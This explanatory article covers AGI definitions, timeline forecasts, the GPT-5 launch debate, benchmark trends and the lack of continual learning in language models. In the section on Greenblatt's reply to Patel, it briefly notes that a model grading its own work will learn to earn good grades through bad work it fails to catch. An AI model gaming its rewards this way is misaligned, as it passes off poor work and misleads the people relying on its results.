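# When will AGI arrive? The debate after GPT-5 and the missing ability to keep learning

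## What AGI, a timeline and continual learning mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set out to build one, and forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. Part of the disagreement concerns continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements from experience after release without losing earlier abilities. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally stop learning when their developers release them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as one reason for not calling GPT-5 AGI at its launch in August 2025.

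By September 2026, people were also arguing over whether AGI already existed. Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, told the Financial Times that it was too early to say that it did, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Some of these disagreements are about what the machines can do, and others are about what "AGI" means.

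### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter, the company's statement of principles, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The definition is economic, but OpenAI doesn't specify how large a share of work counts as "most" or which humans the system has to outperform. Physical work seems to count, since the definition doesn't exclude it.

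Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, instead defines AGI by comparison with the human mind. Journalists tend to shorten his definition; Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026) gives it as the ability to perform any intellectual task a human can. His own version is more demanding. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the ability to create a new theory of physics on the level of general relativity or a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence, such as an elite athlete's control of their body. When Kantrowitz objected that this sounded like superintelligence, Hassabis answered that Einstein did such work with an ordinary human brain, so it is within the human range.

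The third definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. It requires a commercially available system that meets two conditions. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (measured by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Second, running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The first condition is hard to meet because a system that falls short in even one occupation fails. A footnote in the same publication gives a different standard, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

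Three imaginary systems show how far the definitions come apart.

| Imaginary system | OpenAI's Charter | Hassabis | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats top professionals in every desk job at twice their cost; cannot control a robot or invent a theory | Depends on whether desk work makes up most of the economy's value | Fails | Passes |
| Outdoes people at everything, robotics and invention included, at twenty times their cost | Passes | Passes | Fails |
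| Outdoes average workers at most jobs, warehouses included, but trails the best tenth in many professions | Passes, if "humans" means average workers | Fails | Fails |

Other definitions have the same problem. The forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics in its definition, which makes it hard to meet, but leaves out long projects and original scientific insight. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a model could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

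Of the three definitions in the table, only Hassabis's includes learning. He told Kantrowitz that learning is almost a defining feature of AGI, because "general" means able to learn in any domain. Under the other two definitions, a model that never learns after release could in principle qualify if it did the work well enough. Much of the dispute over continual learning is about whether any such model could.

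### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some named milestone, will arrive. A full timeline gives a probability for each possible year and for "never". The median is the year by which the probability of arrival reaches 50%. Two forecasters can share a median of 2040 even if one puts nearly all the probability between 2038 and 2042 and the other spreads it from next year to the end of the century. The second forecaster gives early arrival a higher probability, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for it.

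In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Asked when this would happen if it does, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These dates are a conditional forecast because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

Multiplying 80% by 50% gives an implied chance of AGI by 2050 of about 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance would be 62.5% if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because the two medians may not come from the same expert. Still, "experts say 2050", like the institute's own heading, leaves out the condition and makes the panel's forecast sound several years earlier than it is.

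Hassabis gives ranges, and over 2026 they have moved closer:

- In January he told Kantrowitz five to ten years.
- In February Business Standard reported five to eight.
- In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said around 2030, plus or minus a year.
- By October he was at two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, who draws on a Wall Street Journal profile and notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

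His definition stayed much the same throughout, so the change seems to reflect a new view of progress. He attached no probability to any of these ranges, which makes them hard to compare with a survey. "Plus or minus a year" could mean he sees a 50% chance that AGI will arrive in that range, or that he is nearly certain it will.

Differences in definition mostly don't explain the gap of roughly twenty years between Hassabis's date and the panel's. Hassabis sets a higher bar for creativity and physical skill, yet he gives the earlier date. The panel's cost limit and the need for a majority to agree make its date later, but probably not by two decades.

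### How a model is made, and why its weights stay fixed

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, which predicts the next token (a word or part of one) at each point. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Repeating this process gives the network knowledge of grammar and facts, and a good deal of reasoning ability.

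Developers then train the model further, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers first and then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Training with automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

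The model stops learning after training. "We train these systems, freeze them and put them out in the world," Hassabis said in the talk that Business Standard reported. Telling a chatbot that it made a mistake does not change its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives two reasons for leaving it that way. If every piece of feedback changed the model, hostile users could teach it racism, and well-meaning ones would in time train away what it learned before release. Another reason is practical, since a developer tests one particular set of weights, and the results apply less and less to a model that keeps changing.

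### Catastrophic forgetting

Transformer's second reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it trains on new material. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) dates the first work on the problem to 1989. Skills such as French, chess and tax law depend on overlapping sets of weights, so training on tax documents changes weights that the network also uses for French. Nothing in those documents moves the weights back to where French needs them.

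*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of continual learning mathematically. Tasks arrive one after another, and at step *k* the learner should keep its total expected error on tasks 1 to *k* low, even though the data for tasks 1 to *k* − 1 are gone or scarce. If all the old data were still available, one could retrain on everything together, and the main difficulty would be expense.

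Large models still lose old abilities when they are trained on new tasks. In experiments that Hou and colleagues review, knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as researchers fine-tuned models on one task after another, and within the range tested (1 to 7 billion weights) the larger models forgot more. The effects of safety training also weakened. But another study in their survey found that part of the measured loss was recoverable, because the knowledge was still in the network and the model had only stopped applying it to the old task. A low score after retraining may therefore overstate how much the model has lost.

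This reflects a trade-off between stability, which is keeping what a model has learned, and plasticity, which is its readiness to change. A frozen model is perfectly stable but has no plasticity, while a model that retrained heavily on every remark would change readily but struggle to keep what it had learned. Too much stability is also harmful because facts go out of date. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls a failure to replace an old fact with a new one "catastrophic memorizing".

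### A formal statement of continual learning

*Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark paper from October 2026, has a definition broad enough to cover most of what people mean by the term:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the model's weights and *s* for a persistent state outside them, such as saved notes or stored procedures. The letter *e* stands for experience, which includes what the system did, the results, and any feedback. *U* is the rule that updates the weights, the outside state, or both, based on their current values and the experience. With frozen weights, the equation reduces to Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so all the learning happens in the outside state. Under the definition, updates should also improve later work while preserving useful earlier abilities.

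Continual learning differs from some related ideas because it requires what a model learns to persist. Online learning requires only that a model alternate between predicting, receiving feedback and updating as experience arrives. Test-time training adjusts a model while it is in use, and counts towards continual learning only if the adjustment lasts beyond the task.

By this definition, a chatbot that keeps good notes already does some continual learning. But Hassabis told Kantrowitz that having a user's data in the context window falls short of a technique that "actually changes the model over time", and that nobody has solved that problem. People who say continual learning is missing may therefore be describing the same product as people who say it has begun to work.

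The benchmark tests the notebook kind of learning. It has 120 professional tasks with five levels each. The best system, with its weights frozen, cleared 47.7% of the levels even with feedback and a second try. That figure depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as on learning, because a system that fails one level forfeits the levels above it.

### One correction, from Monday to Friday

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to prepare sales figures. On Monday a manager corrects it, explaining that the company's financial year begins in April, so "first quarter" means April to June. On Friday she asks which dates the third-quarter review covers. The right answer is October to December, which requires a small inference from Monday's correction.

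The manager wants the correction to last and to carry over to the third quarter. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* has a measure close to each of these. Backward transfer is accuracy on an earlier task at the end of a series of tasks, minus accuracy just after training on that task; a fall from 70% to 55% gives −15 points, which is forgetting. Forward transfer is the gain on a task that the system has not yet trained on.

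The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. Monday's correction is in it, so the assistant's next answers reflect the correction without any change to the model's weights. This is called in-context learning. If she asks about the third quarter again within ten minutes, the assistant will probably get it right, but the correction is gone if she opens a new session on Friday. Keeping one session open all week might keep the correction available, as long as the text still fits. Transformer puts the largest windows at one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels.

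External memory can carry information into a new session. The software surrounding the model (its harness) saves a note and puts it back into the context window later, which is how a chatbot can seem to remember a user. The note will still exist on Friday, but it may not help. A search prompted by "third-quarter review" has to find a note about April, and if the note reads only "Q1 = April to June", the model has to work out the other quarters. The assistant may also have saved nothing, since in current products the model has some choice about what to keep. Notes suit facts like this one much better than skills, such as the manager's sense of which chart will persuade her board.

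The company could instead fine-tune a copy of the model on its own corrections. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. If somebody runs the training by Thursday, the copy may give the right answer on Friday with no reminder in its context. One sentence is too little to train on, though, so the company would need many examples. The copy might still learn too narrowly, getting the "first quarter" right but the third wrong, or too broadly, starting every company's year in April, including clients'. It might also forget things it could do before, so somebody has to test its old abilities again. Transformer compares the added weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but can't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

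That leaves the next version of the model, which the developer may release months later. Monday's correction will reach it only if the developer collects the conversation and trains on it, and even then not by Friday. This correction should be left out because it is true of only one company, and the new version will serve everybody. A correction about a common programming error, by contrast, could help every user, even on tasks that the original user never saw. But it would be expensive to add. Transformer describes developers retraining on everything the model had already learned plus the new material, while Hou and colleagues describe further rounds of training on an existing model, each of which can make it lose some of what it learned in earlier rounds.

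## The release of GPT-5 and what people concluded from it

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. In between, the company had released several models under other names, including o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, and left paying ChatGPT users to choose among them. According to *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models* (Albergotti, 2025), GPT-5 was meant to replace all of them for ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

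GPT-5 was several models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of the launch page, describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model that works through hard ones at length before answering, and a router that chooses between them. The router bases its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and wording such as a request to think hard. OpenAI also planned to keep training the router on signals from real use, such as users switching models. So one small part of GPT-5 learned after release, though only about which model should answer.

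OpenAI called GPT-5 its "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet" in *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025). The company claimed record results in mathematics, coding and health questions, and fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model makes with confidence). In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 also beat the company's earlier models on tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law and logistics. Altman told journalists that using it felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). GPT-5 was the first reasoning model available to users of the free version.

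### Why Altman didn't call it AGI

In a briefing before the launch, Altman called GPT-5 "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", but said that by most people's definition of AGI, "we're still missing something quite important, or many things quite important". His main example, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, was that the model doesn't continuously learn from new things it finds after deployment. He said that ability "to me feels like AGI".

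The definition in OpenAI's Charter doesn't mention learning, so Altman was using a different test from his own company's. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, said he had never heard Altman point to the lack of continual learning before. Newman took Altman to mean that AGI will arrive once models learn continuously, which is a stronger claim than the words Windows Central quotes. Altman called continual learning "one big one" among possibly many missing things, so he thought AGI needs it, but his words leave open whether it would be enough.

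He also had commercial reasons to be careful with the term "AGI". Windows Central notes that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, could lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared AGI, and that the two companies were renegotiating their partnership at the time.

The same week, CNBC asked Altman whether GPT-5 moved the world any closer to AGI. "I think it's not a super useful term," he answered, according to Newsio (2025), which reposted the CNBC report and explains that rapid advances make the concept harder to define. He had a point about definitions, but he had also told reporters that GPT-5 was "a significant step along the path to AGI", which makes sense only if the term means something.

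### The launch goes wrong

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and its other older models when it released GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and found GPT-5 cold, and thousands signed a petition to get the old model back. GPT-5's router also broke, and Altman blamed the failure for many of the early complaints about quality. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* also lists misleading performance graphs and tight usage limits among the problems.

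OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. At a dinner with reporters a week after the launch, Altman admitted that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout" (Platformer, *My dinner with Altman*). Software developers seem to have reacted differently from chatbot users. Altman said that revenue from the API, the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models, roughly doubled in the first 48 hours. He also said that OpenAI had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*), though nobody outside the company could check either statement.

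### The case that progress had stalled

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise badly beyond the examples they train on. Marcus, in *GPT-5*, a post from two days after the launch, called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He relied on four kinds of evidence:

- Users found errors within hours. GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess, mislabelled the parts of objects in pictures it drew, and got the physics wrong in one of OpenAI's own demonstrations.
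- On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it did worse than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released a month earlier. The scores were 9.9% and 16%.
- The public was disappointed. On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour.
- Researchers at Arizona State University had just published a study in which step-by-step reasoning by language models broke down on problems unlike those in training.

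Marcus put the most weight on the Arizona State study because it offered a cause for the models' failures. If models can't generalise beyond their training data, more data and computing power will improve them only on problems similar to those in the data. But the study came out the same week as GPT-5 and almost certainly didn't test it. Marcus conceded that GPT-5 might be "a moderate quantitative improvement" and that it answered several of his first questions correctly, but he complained that it failed in the same ways as earlier models.

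*The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking* (Marcus, 2025), published in the New York Times on 3 September, went further. It criticised scaling, the idea that training models on ever more data with ever more hardware would eventually produce AGI. Marcus wrote that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam" and that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote". He also cited Grok 4, which he said had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better, and Meta's Llama 4, which most people regarded as a failure. He wanted research money to go instead to systems that have explicit models of the world, start with some built-in knowledge of things like space and causality, and combine neural networks with symbolic logic.

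The essay opens by saying Altman had implied that GPT-5 could amount to AGI. Altman did encourage high expectations. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. But at the launch he told reporters that GPT-5 was not AGI.

Other writers reached similar conclusions that month. Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, asked whether AI had plateaued in the university's piece *GPT-5*. He noted that GPT-5 scored 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, against a reported 44% for Grok 4. He also saw the router as the main technical innovation, and wondered whether adding one was an admission that the underlying models couldn't improve much further. He acknowledged that this was partly speculation, since OpenAI hadn't explained how it made the new reasoning model.

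In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, written for the New Yorker, Cal Newport quotes a reviewer's verdict that GPT-5 "was hard to complain about" and comments that people say this sort of thing about a new iPhone. By 25 August, Fortune (2025) was reporting that "the AGI fever is breaking". Among its examples was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years and had since changed his tone.

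### One disappointment, three different claims

Much of this commentary mixed up three claims: that GPT-5 was a disappointing product, that AI progress had slowed, and that models like GPT-5 lack some ability that AGI requires, such as learning on the job. Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

The petition and the broken router are good evidence about the product, but not about the pace of progress. Measuring that pace requires scoring many models on the same scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. These are some of Epoch's scores, with the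 one for GPT-6 Astra taken from its September 2026 page on that model.

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
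| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

GPT-5 was about 24 points above GPT-4 but only 3 points above o3, which paying users had been able to use since April. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it would probably have looked like a breakthrough.

Free users moved to GPT-5 from GPT-4o, a gain of about 21 points by Epoch's score. Many didn't notice an improvement that large, and the router may be part of the reason. Epoch scored GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, but the router sent most everyday questions to the fast model, so the score doesn't describe the answers people usually got to those questions.

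Marcus and Rovatsos each picked a benchmark on which Grok 4 was ahead, but across all the benchmarks in the index, Grok 4 scores 146.9, about 3 points below GPT-5.

According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best of those models, o1-mini, scored 136.6. Adding 14 points a year to that gives about 149 in August 2025, so GPT-5 was on trend. Epoch fitted the trend to data that include GPT-5, which guarantees some agreement, but a real stall would still have left GPT-5 well below the trend.

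### Greenblatt's update

GPT-5 was on trend, which counted against forecasts that progress would accelerate. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected an acceleration, and he explained how his forecast changed in the organisation's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He was forecasting when AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development, a narrower milestone than most definitions of AGI.

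Greenblatt used measurements by METR, a research group that estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought very fast progress was plausible. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and if both this and their largest training runs worked well, he thought models might be completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. He also thought they might get close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and reach 75–80% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. GPT-5's time horizon was around two hours.

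The trend had still sped up. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer history. That made progress in 2025 roughly 50% faster than the historical rate. But he thought the data also fitted a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to near the old pace.

He expected a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years. Going from two hours to two working weeks (80 hours) takes a little over five doublings, or about two and a half years at that rate, which matches his estimate of early 2028. He put a harder milestone, month-long tasks at 80% reliability, four years away. He thought AI might start speeding up AI research substantially around that point.

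His probability of full automation by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. About half of the ten percentage points he removed from the years before 2029 moved to the following four years, and the rest moved to later dates or never. This greatly lowered his odds of very early arrival but changed his overall forecast only slightly.

He arrived at the first drop by estimating each stage in turn. For AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, the length of tasks it can handle would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. Because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, his median estimate was that automating all research engineering would take around two years more. Automating all of AI research might then take another three months to a year and a half. Completing every stage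 before 2029 would require unusually fast progress and probably a breakthrough.

Greenblatt also saw a reason to raise his probability for 2033, because steady progress in 2025 made it less likely that AI had levelled off soon after GPT-4. He judged that this didn't fully offset the absence of a sudden acceleration. So he moved in the same direction as the writers who saw a stall, but for a different reason. He had thought progress might become much faster, and it had become only somewhat faster.

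His 170-day estimate later looked too cautious. In January 2026, METR used a revised set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

One reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into a single release. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model that matched its competitors, rather than the most impressive one it could build. This objection only partly applies to Greenblatt, because his update drew on the whole of 2025. It applies much more to people who treated GPT-5 as the test of scaling.

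### GPT-5 was not a bigger training run

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI trained each numbered generation with roughly 100 times more computing power ("compute") than the one before. Pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations if the pattern had continued, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why.

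Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow it. Epoch estimates that the post-training methods behind reasoning models let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its hypothetical example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new methods would have produced a model about as good with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

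OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't because post-training a large model takes many experiments and a lot of specially made training material, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, particularly Anthropic in coding. So OpenAI took a smaller model and post-trained it as much as it could in the time it had.

On Epoch's account, OpenAI scaled down the training run for GPT-5, which weakens Marcus's inference. The model's results can't "decisively" show what happens when a developer scales a training run up. OpenAI contributed to the mistake. When reporters asked whether scaling laws still held, Altman said they "absolutely" did.

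Epoch's account is uncertain, partly because OpenAI hasn't published the figures and partly because it's unclear how to count compute when a large model generates training data for a smaller one. The comparison also covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, Epoch thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

A better argument for Marcus would start from GPT-4.5, which did use much more pretraining compute. Epoch thinks it was probably an attempt at a "GPT-5". It scored 137.6 on the index, 5 points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. Greenblatt also took OpenAI's decision not to build GPT-5 on a substantially better pretrained model as some evidence that returns from pretraining had become weak. Llama 4 supports this argument too, since Epoch notes that its largest version used a great deal of compute without clearly beating the best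 competitors. But Grok 4 doesn't support it well, because it scores 16 points above Grok 2 on the index, which is hard to describe as "only moderately better".

So Marcus was probably right that making pretraining bigger no longer improved models as much as it used to. But companies had found that they could scale post-training, so this didn't necessarily mean AI progress was running out. It was unclear how long post-training could keep growing so fast. Epoch expected it to cost as much as pretraining within about a year, after which its growth would have to slow, and forecast that "GPT-6" would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

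### What happened to the trend afterwards

For about three months after GPT-5's release, a stall looked plausible. Before mid-November 2025, only OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 on the index, by 0.3 points. Then Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153, and the leading score kept rising through 2026.

GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted the claim in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, scored 167, which is 17 points higher than GPT-5 scored about thirteen months earlier. That is a gain of nearly 16 points a year, slightly above Epoch's trend of 14 points a year. The best score had taken 21 months to rise by a similar amount from GPT-4 to o1.

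Epoch AI's longer comparison also counts against a slowdown. In data up to December 2025, the best score on its index of benchmarks had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and GPT-5 came out well into this faster period. The view that progress had stalled was therefore wrong about the overall trend, at least for the year that followed. The expectation of roughly steady progress was much more accurate, though the index doesn't measure whether gains in ordinary work kept pace. It also doesn't refute Marcus's claim that new models fail in the same ways as old ones, because a combined score can rise while particular weaknesses remain.

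### The missing ability

None of this has much to do with the ability Altman said was missing. Rovatsos had also listed it as one of GPT-5's limits, writing that the model "cannot learn from its own experience". A model can score higher on the index because training gave it more knowledge and better reasoning, and still learn nothing from its users.

There is some evidence that the gap Altman described outlasted a year of rapid gains elsewhere. By July 2026 the best index score was more than 12 points above GPT-5's. That month Epoch launched EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they appear to struggle, though one board game is a narrow test.

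Newman gave a reason to think the gap could eventually slow the trend as well. He called GPT-5 "uneventful", though he also reproduced METR's graph with the model added and said task length was still doubling steadily. He was concerned about much longer tasks. A programmer who finishes one part of a project understands the rest a little better, and those small lessons may add up to a new plan. If a company splits the project among AI agents and discards each agent's memory when its part is done, nobody accumulates the lessons. Training models on whole projects doesn't easily solve this, because reinforcement learning gets roughly one bit of information (success or failure) from each attempt, and an attempt at a month-long project takes a month.

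People usually reply that a model can keep the whole project in its context window. Newman doubted this would work for large projects, because longer windows are expensive and people are far better than models at choosing what to keep in mind. If he is right, progress should slow as tasks get longer, regardless of what the 2025 benchmarks showed. "Everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job," he wrote. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had made much the same point in June 2025, two months before GPT-5's launch, and lengthened his AGI timeline because of it.

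## Dwarkesh Patel's argument that models cannot learn on the job

Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast, and by mid-2025 his guests' forecasts for AGI ranged from two years to twenty. Patel (2025) explained in an essay that June why he had moved towards the later dates. He thought the newest models could reason, but they didn't get better at a job by doing it, and he expected this to stop them replacing most office workers for years. Transformer's account of continual learning begins with the essay.

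Patel's evidence came mostly from making his podcast. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models. The tools rewrote automatic transcripts to read well, picked clips to post online, and wrote essays with him one passage at a time. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so models ought to be good at them, but he rated the results five out of ten. A new employee might also start at five but would improve, and Patel found no way to make the models improve.

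### The argument step by step

Patel's reasoning has four premises:

- People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
- Users can teach a model only by giving it instructions.
- Instructions and summaries lose much of the tacit knowledge that comes from practice.
- There is no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, so a fix will probably take more than a few years.

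He concludes that models will soon automate many tasks without replacing the employees who do them.

Patel uses a saxophone lesson to show what is wrong with teaching models by instruction. Normally a child blows into the instrument, hears the result and adjusts. In his version, each student gets one attempt. At the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. The notes get longer and better, but nobody practises. Each student represents a new session with a model, and the notes are the prompt. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which start each session already able to write competently.

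His observations from within a session are better evidence. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few suggestions were bad, but they became good after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. The model had picked up something of his style, which it lost when the session ended. In long sessions, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, compresses the earlier part into a summary. Patel found that it would later undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to lose even more outside software, where less of the work exists as text.

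Besides giving a model instructions, developers can also teach it by fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning. Patel answered that somebody has to build a training exercise for each small part of the job. His human editors got very good without such exercises, by noticing things themselves. He also considered a model that turns a general comment into its own practice problems, but thought this sounded "really hard".

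The conclusion depends on the difference between a task and a job. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite Patel's transcripts, yet he still paid a person to do it, because the person learned his preferences. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on Patel's podcast that white-collar work would be automated within about five years even if AI progress stopped, because data on office tasks is easy to collect. Patel thought that under 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He didn't say how he arrived at this number. Losing even a fifth of office jobs would still be a huge change.

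### Taxes in 2028, learning in 2032

Patel named two dates at which he would take an even bet. He has since changed his overall forecast a great deal, but people usually quote these dates.

Patel's earlier forecast was 2028, for an AI that could do his small business's taxes end to end as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. He gave three reasons to doubt it would come sooner. First, an AI has to work for perhaps two hours before anyone can score the attempt, which slows down reinforcement learning. Second, there is no body of data on how people use computers comparable to the internet's text. Third, even ideas that look simple in hindsight take a long time to get working, as reasoning models did. He compared the state of computer use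 with GPT-2, and noted that getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years.

Patel's other date was 2032, for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months as his video editor, it would understand his channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. He based the date on little more than the pace of past progress. GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, so another seven years seemed long enough for someone to find a way for models to learn on the job.

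Patel's median estimate was 2032, but he called superintelligence in 2028 "totally plausible". He thought the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply after 2030. Developers had been increasing the computing power used for training more than fourfold a year, and the supply of chips, electricity and money couldn't support that growth for long. If AGI didn't arrive by about 2030, it might take until the 2040s.

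### Kokotajlo and Greenblatt reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI taking over AI research, replied under Patel's essay that they mostly agreed. He matched the tax task to an AI that programs better than the best people, a milestone he expected in early 2028. They differed only about learning on the job, which he gave a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

Kokotajlo explained the four-year gap by arguing that research on algorithms speeds up once AI can program that well, and speeds up again when AI does all of the research. A discovery that seems due in 2032 would then arrive later in 2028. He expected a crude version first, in which developers add a round of fine-tuning every week and then every day, with a growing share of data from real work, until somebody finds a better method. Patel's date depended on research continuing at roughly its usual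 speed, so Kokotajlo could accept everything Patel said about current models and still reject the date.

Greenblatt also agreed with much of the essay, and gave roughly 2032 as his median for "things going crazy". He objected mainly to the essay's contrast between reinforcement learning and human learning. He thinks people learn at work mostly by finding out, from a colleague or on their own, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. A model could train on both kinds of feedback.

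On this view, models are worse than people in two respects, both matters of degree. They check their own work less reliably, which is a serious problem in training because a model that trains on its own grades will learn to do whatever earns a good grade, including bad work that it fails to catch. They also learn less from each attempt (lower sample efficiency). Greenblatt said models were improving in both respects.

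Greenblatt also doubted that learning was usually the main obstacle. In mid-2025, AI agents did worse than human programmers who had three hours for a task. Nobody learns much about a job in three hours, so the agents must have been failing for other reasons. Greenblatt thought they were often confused or bad at acting on their own. This is a strong argument about that period, but it gets weaker as models improve, because once they can do the three-hour tasks, the remaining work is more likely to require months of experience.

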